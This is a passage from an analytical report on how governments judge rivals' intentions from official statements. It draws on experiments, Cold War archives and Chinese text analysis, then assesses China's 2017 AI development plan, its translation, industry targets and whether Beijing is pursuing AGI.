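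Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in June how important it was for their country to lead in AI, and whether the United States or China was ahead. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a January survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about military uses of AI. Neither survey can show how much a declared goal changes anyone's estimate of a rival's intent. To test that directly, researchers could show officials the same pledge to lead the world in AI, attach a budget to it for half of them, and ask them all how likely the speaker was to seek dominance.

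### From students to governments

A student playing for a few dollars decides alone, in minutes, under rules the experimenter has explained, while a government has advisers and months to think, and may misjudge what a lead in AI is worth. These differences weaken some findings more than others.

Yoder and Haynes argue that if students reason less well than policymakers, the students' behaviour should differ more from what the theory predicts. A predicted pattern that still appears among students, such as riskier cooperation being more credible, should therefore also appear among officials. The low rate of cooperation is less certain to carry over, because more experienced players might do better. Yoder and Haynes note, however, that many of their participants studied economics in a highly ranked programme and probably understood the incentives better than most people.

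Tingley and Walter similarly concede that early threats would reveal less than they did in the laboratory if all leaders were skilled at such games. But they suspect that leaders vary in skill about as much as students do.

Studies of elites partly support the view that experience does not remove such differences. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) found that military officers gathered less information than students and were more reluctant to take no action. This is a reason not to treat students as stand-ins for officers, but it does not suggest that officers are closer to the careful reasoners of game theory. Yoder and Haynes reply that civilian policymakers may differ from officers, and that the study used realistic stories, which leave more room for differences than an abstract game with fixed payoffs.

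A larger study, *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston 2026), tested how American experts read Chinese statements. It surveyed 1,270 foreign policy experts in December 2022, including 255 who had held policy posts under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump, and put the same questions to 1,931 members of the public. Everyone read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said concerns about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, were overstated.

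Some respondents were given no reason for this claim. Others read that China was waiving or restructuring African debts, that the programme could benefit everyone, including the United States, or that it was only fair to let China invest as America did. Forgiving debt costs China money, while the other two reasons are cheap talk. Although the respondents were experts, Lin and Ralston found only weak evidence of an American consensus on how threatening China was or how to read its signals. Answering a survey, however, is very different from making a decision in office.

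Laboratory experiments are probably a better guide to how officials interpret messages than to how governments write them. An official reading a rival's plan is one person, shares many habits of mind with student subjects, and seldom suffers personally for misjudging the plan. By contrast, the people who draft a national AI plan spend months on it and may expect it to bring them money or influence. Cai and Wang's senders had much less to gain from misleading anyone, so their honesty is weak evidence that governments will be honest too.

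Listeners in the laboratory also knew much less about the speaker than governments usually do. In Tingley and Walter's experiment, threats worked best on the first challengers, who had no record of the defender's conduct. American officials reading China's 2017 plan were closer to that position than they would be with a similar statement now, which they could compare with years of Chinese spending, regulation and research.

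## Archives and text analysis of official statements

Archives contain what officials wrote about a rival's statements while deciding how to respond, which is evidence that a laboratory cannot produce. These records can show which statements alarmed or reassured the officials, but not, by themselves, whether the statements revealed the speaker's aims. Other researchers have therefore looked for those aims in the wording of official texts.

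### Threats over Berlin

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses more than 18,000 declassified documents to study the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. West Berlin, which the United States, Britain and France controlled, lay more than 100 miles inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the three powers six months to leave. He dropped the ultimatum the following spring but issued a second in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, and in October American and Soviet tanks faced each other 100 yards apart. American officials knew a good deal about Soviet weapons but struggled to judge whether Khrushchev would use force.

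Three sets of documents allowed Katagiri and Min to compare what Soviet officials said with what Americans made of it:

- For private messages, they used 3,977 State Department documents, mostly telegrams in which American diplomats reported conversations with Soviet officials.
- For public statements, they used 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases, which an American intelligence service had collected.
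- For American perceptions, they used 3,726 internal White House documents.

They divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified 1,909 of them by hand. A Soviet passage counted as a sign of resolve if it threatened, openly or by implication, to use force or to cut off access to West Berlin. One broadcast from August 1961, for example, warned that attackers would "be destroyed on their own territory". A White House passage counted if the writer seemed to think the Soviet Union was willing to use force. A statistical model learned from these examples which words went with each classification, then classified the remaining passages.

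To measure actions, Katagiri and Min searched the *New York Times* and found 91 hostile military events. In 81 of them, soldiers stopped or detained Western military convoys and transports. The rest included seven nuclear or missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall.

In an average week, about 2.5 White House documents expressed concern about Soviet resolve. The table shows how much one additional signal raised that number in the long run, as a percentage of the average. Each range covers the estimates from two versions of the model, one of which controls for elections, other Soviet-American disputes and the change of president in 1961.

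| One additional signal | Statements from all sources | Statements from senior officials only |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 12% to 16% | 12% to 15% |
| Private message | 2% to 3% | 5% to 8% |
| Public statement | About −1% | 2% to 3% |

None of the effects of public statements is clearly different from zero. A private threat from a senior Soviet official had roughly half the effect of a hostile action, but that effect was still small. Each such threat led to at most 0.2 additional documents, compared with the roughly one that might have been expected if the White House had registered every threat.

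The theory of audience costs would suggest that public threats are more credible than private ones, since only public threats carry such costs. Katagiri and Min explain the opposite result by the amount of noise around each kind of message. Soviet officials and media produced thousands of public statements about Berlin for audiences at home, in allied countries and in the West. These varied more in hostility than private messages did, even at the height of the crisis in 1961. A busy official reading them could easily miss the one that mattered, or assume it was meant for somebody else.

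President John F. Kennedy seems to have valued private messages for a similar reason. In October 1961 he welcomed Khrushchev's offer of a secret correspondence, partly because letters that neither side would publish could be "free from the polemics" of the Cold War.

The figures may exaggerate the importance of actions. The count included only incidents that a newspaper thought worth reporting, whereas the statements included much routine material. Limiting the statements to those by senior officials reduces this problem but does not remove it. A count of documents also measures attention, not only belief. When East German guards stopped a convoy, somebody in Washington had to write about getting it moving again, whether or not the incident changed anyone's view of Soviet resolve. The method links signals to reactions by their timing, so it cannot prove that a particular message caused a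 particular concern.

Actions can be ambiguous too. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Many Soviet leaders were baffled, and some concluded that President Richard Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

A pledge to lead the world in artificial intelligence resembles the public statements that had the least effect in the Berlin crisis, because it is one of many and addresses several audiences. But a rival has years to study it. Analysts could return to China's 2017 plan as often as they liked, whereas an official who overlooked a broadcast in 1961 had perhaps a week before the next emergency.

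### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Katagiri and Min treat the White House as a single observer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines differences between individual leaders and between leaders and their intelligence services. Her research covered more than 30,000 archival documents and three periods in which a democracy was trying to judge a rival's long-term intentions. She studied what evidence officials used but did not assess whether they were right, because that would require knowing what German and Soviet leaders intended.

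One established theory predicts that observers infer a rival's intentions from the size and growth of its armed forces. Another predicts that they look for costly actions, such as invading a country or signing a treaty that limits weapons. Yarhi-Milo proposed a third theory, selective attention, which holds that leaders favour vivid evidence and evidence that fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services favour what they are best at measuring.

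| Period | Evidence that leaders used most | Evidence that intelligence assessments used most |
|---|---|---|
| Britain judging Germany, 1934–39 | Hitler's assurances, personal meetings and German moves against neighbours | The size and readiness of German forces |
| United States judging the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions in Africa and Afghanistan | The military balance, especially in nuclear weapons |
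| United States judging the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and political reforms | Soviet weapons programmes and economic limits on them |

Leaders in the same government often drew different conclusions from the same costly action. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 convinced President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, already held that view, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. Carter's reaction was partly personal, because he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they had established a frank relationship.

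Ronald Reagan's administration was similarly divided. By the spring of 1988, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had concluded that Soviet intentions had changed. Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defence until 1987, never reached that conclusion, and he rejected both a major arms treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan as evidence of a change. In their joint estimates, the intelligence agencies continued until mid-1989 to treat Gorbachev's concessions as a tactic to gain time for the Soviet economy.

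Leaders also gave weight to cheap talk, especially when they heard it in person. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that Hitler seemed to be a man "who could be relied upon". In September 1987 Shultz trusted a private assurance from the Soviet foreign minister that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Reagan wrote of a "chemistry" with Gorbachev, with whom he held four summits.

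Some officials took public statements seriously as well. In April 1934 Robert Vansittart, the most senior civil servant in Britain's Foreign Office, urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". His evidence included Hitler's writings and German broadcasts and teaching. Brzezinski told Carter that his changing view of the Soviet Union rested on its "behavior and statements". Both men were already more suspicious of the rival state in question than most of their colleagues were. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they fit the survey experiments in which people's existing beliefs shaped how they read a signal.

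Yarhi-Milo examined how democratic governments judge authoritarian ones but could not examine the reverse, because the available records from authoritarian governments are too limited. Her findings are therefore a better guide to how Washington might judge Beijing than the other way around.

If the same habits apply to AI, a president may learn more from a dinner with Xi Jinping than from a Chinese government plan, while intelligence analysts count chips and data centres. Both could then pay too little attention to a published goal, since it is neither a personal impression nor a piece of equipment. Analysts would most likely be interested in the parts they could count, such as budgets and output targets.

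### How repeated threats lose their force

Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government, counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and mid-December 2024, or about one every eight days. Perkovich (2026) judges that only one of them was serious, in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

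Most of the others were what Perkovich calls allusions, which remind listeners that a country has nuclear weapons without specifically threatening to use them. Two weeks before the invasion, for example, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was "one of the world's leading nuclear powers". Others were gestures, such as a missile exercise that Russia filmed from many angles for foreign audiences.

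The exception came in September and October 2022, when Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine. On 21 September Putin said that Russia would use all available weapons to defend its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." American intelligence agencies had also intercepted Russian military communications, and they told President Joe Biden that there was up to a 50% chance of nuclear use if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt.

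Officials therefore reacted to words, military conditions and secret evidence together. After almost every other reported threat, American, British, French or NATO officials said they had seen no preparations to use nuclear weapons.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the words alone were such weak evidence. If a government is seriously considering using nuclear weapons in 1% of weeks, and makes a menacing remark in 90% of those weeks and 60% of ordinary ones, a remark has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It raises the probability of serious intent only from 1% to 1.5%. If the government moves warheads out of storage in half of the serious weeks but only 1% of ordinary ones, that movement has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the probability to about 34%.

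Perkovich suggests four questions for judging a verbal threat:

- Did the leader who controls the weapons make the statement or endorse it?
- Does it contain a clear demand?
- Has the country suffered losses of the kind that its doctrine or leaders have said would justify nuclear use?
- Would it have to act immediately to escape the danger it faces?

Both the answers and the count of threats require judgement. Perkovich cites McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who wrote that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. The scholar Richard Betts used a looser definition and identified at least five American cases, including two within Bundy's period. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether Russia made one serious threat or several, because it did not use a nuclear weapon after any of them.

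Perkovich warns that if journalists call every allusion a threat and nothing happens, people may stop preparing for a real one. He also warns that governments that assume a rival is always bluffing may miss when it has become desperate. Repeated claims about AI could have the same effect. A hundred speeches promising leadership give a rival little more information than one, and may make the next speech easier to ignore even if it announces a new policy.

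Perkovich treats secrecy about military actions as a reason for greater concern. A government that wants to frighten its rival will let the rival see its forces move, while one preparing to attack will try to hide them. By the same logic, a government that hoped to gain a decisive military advantage through AI might do better to keep quiet about it. A publicly announced programme could still be dangerous, but the announcement would be weak evidence of a plan to surprise a rival.

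### What China's official texts suggest about its aims

In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) examine what a government says about itself, whereas the studies so far concern listeners. They analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. Their main sources were the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, speeches by senior officials, and *Qiushi*, a magazine that explains the party's latest policies. They chose these because a party newspaper or a leader's speech carries more authority than the opinion of a retired general or an academic.

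With the help of computer analysis, they traced three expressions:

- "Struggle", which could refer to a contest with foreign powers or to campaigns within China.
- "Rise of the East, decline of the West", which would suggest that Chinese leaders expect to gain at America's expense.
- "No intention to replace the United States", which is a direct denial of the aim that many American analysts attribute to China.

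Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power (one that broadly accepts the existing international order) whose leaders worry more about their regime's stability than about expansion. They describe China's aims as unambiguous, enduring and limited. The main ones are secure borders, sovereignty over places such as Taiwan, Tibet and Hong Kong, and wider trade. They trace almost all of these concerns back to at least the nineteenth century and see no sign that the list has grown with China's power. They therefore argue that a hostile American military posture in the Pacific is unwise.

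One study of hegemony reports "little mention in Chinese discourse" of ambitions for global leadership. This is compatible with China's stated goal of leading in AI, because leading a field of technology is a much narrower aim than leading the world's governments. The study can therefore be right about China's foreign policy but give a rival little evidence of how hard China will compete in AI.

Kang and colleagues answer the charge that such statements are only propaganda by pointing to their audience. The Chinese government repeats its claims of peaceful intent to its own citizens, including children in primary school. They argue that, sincere or not, these claims are "what China wants its own people to believe". Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a commentary on the article, adds that a government that has taught a story to 1.4 billion people suffers politically if it visibly contradicts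 that story. The claim would then work somewhat like a public pledge that carries an audience cost.

How much a denial in schoolbooks adds to an official statement depends on whether a government with larger ambitions would teach it too. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a government seeks hegemony. If 95% of governments with limited aims would deny seeking it, but so would 85% of those that do seek it, a denial lowers the estimate only to about 28%. Now suppose 95% of governments with limited aims would also put the denial in schoolbooks, but only half of the hegemony-seekers would, because teaching it would make later sacrifices harder to justify. Finding it there would lower the estimate to about 18%.

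A state that seeks hegemony may still disavow it. One reader commenting on the Pekingnology article pointed out that rising powers have rarely announced a wish for hegemony. Instead, they have said they were protecting trade, recovering lost territory or resisting another empire, as Japan did with its "co-prosperity sphere". Citizens taught such a story at school may later support expansion while believing that their country opposes it. The reader thought China's official language would probably be much the same whether or not it had hidden ambitions, and did not claim that it has them.

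Pekingnology also objects that many analysts accept China's threatening statements as sincere but dismiss its peaceful ones as lies. It recommends applying the same test to both. That is fair, but the test need not lead to equal trust in both, since a state has reason to exaggerate its peaceful intentions when reassuring rivals and its threats when bargaining with them.

### The objections of 2026

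In the summer of 2026, *International Security* published four letters responding to Kang and colleagues, and their reply. The letters were by Rush Doshi; Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall; Jamie Gruffydd-Jones; and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou.

Gruffydd-Jones welcomes the challenge to the common view that China seeks hegemony, but argues that the data show only China's stated aims. Kang and colleagues accept that "it is impossible to know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric", but defend their evidence by pointing to its domestic audience. Gruffydd-Jones objects that this does not solve the problem, because a government may want its people to believe something it does not believe itself.

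Given this objection, official texts cannot prove intent, but they can still be useful evidence if their likelihood ratio is far enough from 1. Researchers cannot estimate that ratio from a single country's texts. They would need to compare official texts from several rising powers, including some that later expanded and some that did not.

Ghiselli and Hall argue that counting how often a term appears can miss crucial evidence, because Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms. If a speaker condemns "certain countries" for bullying others, a search for "the United States" will not find the passage. The missed passages would tend to be the hostile ones, which would bias the results. A researcher could reduce this bias by having people who know the political vocabulary read a random sample of texts and list the euphemisms.

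The choice of phrases to study can also affect conclusions about intent. Chinese commentators have used the expression "great changes unseen in a century" for shifts that affect the American-led order. It largely dropped out of official language while the United States still looked strong, then returned in 2017. A study of that expression might give a less reassuring picture than a study of official denials that China wants to replace the United States.

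Another objection is that China's pace of operations and tolerance of risk have risen with its capabilities, even if its goals have not changed. Ghiselli makes this argument, according to T.wai, an Italian research institute where he is a fellow. He thinks the original article seriously overlooks China's clashes with its neighbours. A war over Taiwan, which China has long claimed, would also have enormous effects far outside the region, so an old and geographically limited aim can still be very dangerous to others. In Yoder's terms, the texts may reveal the content of China's goals better than their intensity.

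Doshi had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion to Kang and colleagues, arguing in *The Long Game* (2021) that China has a long-term strategy to "displace the United States as world leader". He too relied heavily on Communist Party texts. When specialists disagree this much about the same kind of material, the texts alone are unlikely to settle the matter, and a rival's conclusion will depend partly on which passages its analysts consider most authoritative.

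Official texts can also go out of date. The Asan Forum notes that in 1975 it would have been almost impossible to predict China's goals in 1985, because the country turned towards economic reform in between. China kept its claim to Taiwan through that change but replaced its economic policy. Its territorial aims are therefore more likely to endure than its technology goals, which may depend on what the leadership thinks will make the country rich.

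### Predicting policy from a front page

Analysts who cannot tell whether a government is sincere may still be able to tell when its priorities are about to change. The economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong built the Policy Change Index to predict such changes and described it in *Reading China* (2018). They reasoned that *People's Daily* prepares officials and the public for new policies, so its editors' emphasis should shift before government policy does.

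The index works in three steps:

1. A computer model studies five years of articles and learns to distinguish those on the front page from those on other pages.
2. It then tries to do the same with articles from the following quarter.
3. The index is the gap between its scores on the two sets of articles. If the model scores 0.8 on the old articles and 0.8 on the new ones, the index is zero. If it scores only 0.6 on the new ones, the index is 0.2, which suggests that the editors' priorities have changed.

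Under this method, an article about steel production matters because it is now on page one, when it would once have been on page five. Nobody has to judge whether the article is sincere or choose a list of important phrases in advance.

Chan and Zhong calculated the index for every quarter from 1951 to the third quarter of 2018. They report that it would have given advance warning of two of the largest policy changes in the history of the People's Republic, the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms that began in 1978.

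The index is less useful for changes that editors do not prepare readers for. A government responding to a sudden crisis may act before its newspaper adjusts its coverage, and one that wants to surprise a foreign rival has good reason to leave the coverage unchanged. The index also shows only that priorities have shifted, so an analyst who wants to know the new priorities has to read the articles that the model assigned to the wrong page.

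False alarms are another difficulty. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose China made ten major policy changes during the 271 quarters the index covers, and the index rose before eight of them. If it also rose in 10% of the other 261 quarters, it would have given about 26 false alarms, and only 8 of its 34 warnings (24%) would have been right. Chan and Zhong also designed the index already knowing when the major changes had happened, so its successes in 1958 and 1978 are weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance would be.

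Even so, the index suggests that public texts can contain information that rivals do not use. Katagiri and Min found that public statements hardly affected the White House, but they did not test whether those statements would have helped it predict Soviet policy. Officials might have ignored the statements because they were uninformative, or because there were too many to read. A computer can read all of them and detect a gradual change that no single article would reveal.

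The two kinds of research also study different types of statement. The Soviet threats over Berlin were coercive bargaining, while *People's Daily* also gives guidance to China's own officials. Texts written partly for a government's own officials are probably better evidence of what it will put effort into than of whether it would fight.

Official texts could become less informative if foreigners reacted to them. If Washington tightened its chip controls whenever *People's Daily* put AI on its front page, Chinese leaders would have a reason to move it to an inside page. But this would also signal to their own officials that AI had become less important.

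## China's declared AI goals and what followed

China's 2017 plan for artificial intelligence is the kind of official text a government writes mainly for its own staff. Two of its three deadlines, 2020 and 2025, have passed, so analysts can compare the plan with more than nine years of China's conduct. Few other declared AI goals are old enough for such a comparison.

### Who wrote the plan, and for whom

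The State Council signed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it twelve days later. A covering notice is addressed to the governments of China's provinces, autonomous regions and largest cities, and to the ministries and agencies under the State Council. In one English version, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the notice ends with the words "please carefully implement". DigiChina's better-known translation omits the list of recipients, so its readers can easily mistake the plan for an announcement to the world.

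The Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), includes a line marking it for public release. Chinese leaders must therefore have expected foreigners to read it, but its instructions are all for people in China. The final part, for example, tells officials to use the media to make AI development "a consensus in all of society".

The State Council put the office responsible for carrying out the plan inside the science ministry, which Creemers and colleagues saw as the main force behind the plan. Wang Zhigang, a vice minister there, presented it publicly. In *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Wang calls the plan a major step towards making China "a global leader in science and technology".

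The Chinese text sets out three steps:

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall, in step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall, with China a main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

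Each step also includes rules. By 2025, China was to have a first set of AI laws and ethical norms and be able to assess and control the safety of AI systems.

### "A major", "the primary" or "the premier"

The best-known phrase in the plan is 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "main", "major" or "primary", so a translator has to decide whether China wants to be one such centre or the only one.

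Translators have worded the goal differently in English. On the day of the release, the Chinese government's English website gave it as "a global innovation center" in *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017). Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, used "a major center" in *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), although its headline made the goal sound larger and five years closer. DigiChina has "the world's primary AI innovation center", while *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), from the American security think tank CNAS, has "the world's premier". Creemers and colleagues used both "primary" and "premier" in the same commentary.

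Becoming a major centre is a more modest goal than becoming the premier centre, because several countries can be major centres at once. Near the beginning, the plan uses the same two words, 世界主要, to describe the developed countries that already have AI strategies, and DigiChina translates the phrase there as "the world's major". This supports the modest reading of the 2030 goal but does not prove it, because the earlier passage is about several countries and the goal is about one.

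The English also omits the word "overall" (总体). In Chinese, the 2030 goal is for theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level overall, which leaves room for China to trail in some fields. More than one country can also be at a world-leading level. But other passages are plainly competitive. Officials are to build a "first-mover advantage" and occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

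A rival that reads only the English may therefore draw too strong a conclusion. Many governments with limited aims would say they hoped to become a major centre, but fewer would say they intended to be the premier one. In the earlier example with invented figures, a difference of that kind determined whether the estimated probability that a rival sought dominance rose from 30% to 33% or to 56%.

### The industry targets and the official count

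In 2017 the research firm iiMedia put China's AI industry at 15.2 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global, so the first target required it to grow about tenfold in three years. After 2020 the targets imply growth of only about 20% a year.

By official figures, China's core AI industry reached three times its 2025 target and passed its 2030 target five years early. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), from March, reports that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the 2025 total at 1.2 trillion yuan. The latest figure, given by an industry ministry official in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), from 2 December, is more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), with over 6,600 AI companies.

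The count deserves some caution. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) attributes the figure to a research institute under the industry ministry, so the ministry that promotes the industry also measures it. The institute estimated that the industry had grown by 40% in a year. The State Council did not define "core" in 2017, and the 15.2 billion yuan figure came from a different organisation. The two figures imply 79-fold growth in eight years, or about 73% a year, but some of that growth may come from counting more companies as AI companies.

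Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of how determined the Chinese government was. China would probably have beaten these targets even if its government had been half-hearted about them, because demand for AI rose sharply around the world after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and China already had large internet companies with the data and engineers to respond.

### A wish list for local officials

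The State Council did not attach a budget to the plan. In the section on resources, it told officials to make full use of existing funds and research bases, with public money guiding investment and the market leading it. In *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018), Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese technology, explained how such a document can still change behaviour.

Sheehan contrasted the plan with China's high-speed railways. Central officials designed the rail network, state-owned companies built most of it, and the government spent about $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track in a decade. In AI, private companies do most of the work, and officials in Beijing could not have designed the results in advance.

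In English, the plan's strategic goals take up 530 words, while the list of tasks takes up 6,704. The tasks include maritime robots, parcel sorting and smart fisheries. Sheehan called them a "wish list" and argued that they mattered more than the goals, which are too abstract to guide a mayor. The Communist Party does not publish its criteria for promoting officials, but once the State Council had endorsed AI, an ambitious official could expect to stand out by delivering something on the list.

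Sheehan gave examples of what local officials did next. A district police force in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved there. The plan in effect gave such officials permission to spend and invited companies to bid.

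National ministries also responded. The industry ministry issued a three-year plan with measurable targets (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018). The education ministry followed in 2018 with a plan for universities that was "written specifically to implement" the State Council's plan, according to CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*.

The plan could have had these effects without being a message to rivals. Another page by MacroPolo describes the 2030 goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs that promoting AI would bring rewards. The goal had to sound grand to motivate them, whether or not Chinese leaders had ever thought about overtaking the United States. The plan's tasks are better evidence of intent than the goal, because they indicate where local money is likely to go.

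But local enthusiasm does not guarantee national capability. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars of waste. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant on Chinese policy, describes some of it in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest Five-Year Plan. Local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers, and the central government now wants to control where new ones go. A foreign analyst who treated those data centres as part of a strategy to overtake the United States would have been partly mistaken, because local officials built some of them to win promotion.

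Sheehan noted exceptions. Beijing took a more direct role in developing AI chips, in military projects and in naming four companies as a "national team". In those areas, central documents are a more direct guide to what the central government itself will do.

### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public services. The document set targets of more than 70% adoption for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also brought back two phrases from the 2017 plan, "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

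The difficulty of these targets depends on what officials count. Shipments of AI-enabled phones, computers and similar devices passed 100 million in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua, so officials might easily reach 70% by counting devices. Factories are further behind. Li said in March that just over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In December the ministry again put adoption among major manufacturers at more than 30%.

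Survey data also make it hard to credit government targets with the spread of AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a McKinsey survey in which the share of organisations using AI rose from 19% to 56% in Greater China and from 16% to 57% in North America. AI spread just as fast in North America, where no government had set such a target. Most of the increase probably came before AI Plus could have had much effect, so the survey tests the earlier Chinese policies rather than the new targets.

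China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six times in the 2021 plan, as the economist Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina forum. Chorzempa also points to its military metaphors and talk of winning "the strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. Much of that language is old, since officials were already supposed to seize the "strategic initiative" in AI in 2017. The increase in mentions is better evidence of a change in priorities, but AI became far more important everywhere between 2021 and 2026, so even a government with modest aims would probably have written about it more often.

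The Five-Year Plan also relies on incentives, which Charles Sun, a researcher at Yale, describes in the same forum. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when public bodies compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public contracts increasingly required it. Firms that adapt this early are responding to the direction of policy as much as to any single document.

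The State Council's international aims took longer to produce results. In 2017 it told officials to promote the creation of an international AI organisation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

The 2017 text suggests a commercial motive for this aim, which appears next to instructions to promote Chinese AI in Belt and Road countries and to write international standards jointly. International work on safety comes in a separate passage about laws and ethics. By 2026 the official emphasis was broader. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Proposing an organisation or giving a speech about consensus commits China to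 little, so a rival would learn more from any limits that China accepted as a member.

### Is China racing for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Leading American companies openly pursue it, and analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government is also pursuing it.

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". It appears once in the 2017 plan, in an item on mathematical models and theory within a box of research topics. DigiChina's translators rendered it as "common AI", so a search of their translation for "AGI" will not find it. Another passage states a human-level ambition more clearly. Its goal is to develop systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but these systems combine people and machines.

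One group of analysts thinks China has priorities other than artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the idea of an AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and argues that Chinese strategy favours long-term development. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who focus on widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer. The government's annual work report for 2026 omitted AGI. The Five-Year Plan includes it only as something to "explore", and the writer Johanna Costigan concludes in the DigiChina forum that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

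Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, disagrees. Johnson argues that the government pursues AGI and practical uses together, because practical uses bring income and public support while research brings independence from foreign technology. The evidence includes:

- The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries.
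- Measures that Beijing's city government issued in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui the same year.
- A Shanghai programme of April 2025 that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.
- A meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in the same month, at which Xi called for China to seize the advantage in AI.

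A CSET article similarly argues that China is ahead of the United States in putting AI to use but has not lost interest in AGI.

Johnson's evidence about local governments is much stronger than the evidence about central leaders, because the cities and provinces named AGI explicitly. Johnson infers a "tacit endorsement" from the Politburo meeting and concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in an important 2018 speech. Johnson also treats an industry ministry instruction about "general large models" as evidence of AGI policy, but these are all-purpose models of the kind behind ordinary chatbots, and the Five-Year Plan lists them separately from AGI. Johnson is also inconsistent about the 2017 plan, saying at one point that its definition of new AI included AGI and at another that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not name it.

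Sheehan's account offers a simpler explanation for some of the local programmes. If Beijing rewards officials for promoting AI, some of them will choose the most ambitious-sounding version, whatever central leaders think of it. This explanation fits the Beijing institute less well, because national ministries helped to create it.

### Spending, chips and laboratories

China's public spending does not settle whether the country is pursuing AGI or practical applications of AI. Much of the support that the DigiChina forum describes, such as bank loans to technology firms and cheaper electricity, would help a company selling factory software as much as one pursuing AGI. The Five-Year Plan contains measures that suit each reading. It provides for a national network that sends computing work to underused data centres, which is more useful for ordinary customers than for training one enormous model.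 It also includes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which a laboratory pursuing AGI would want.

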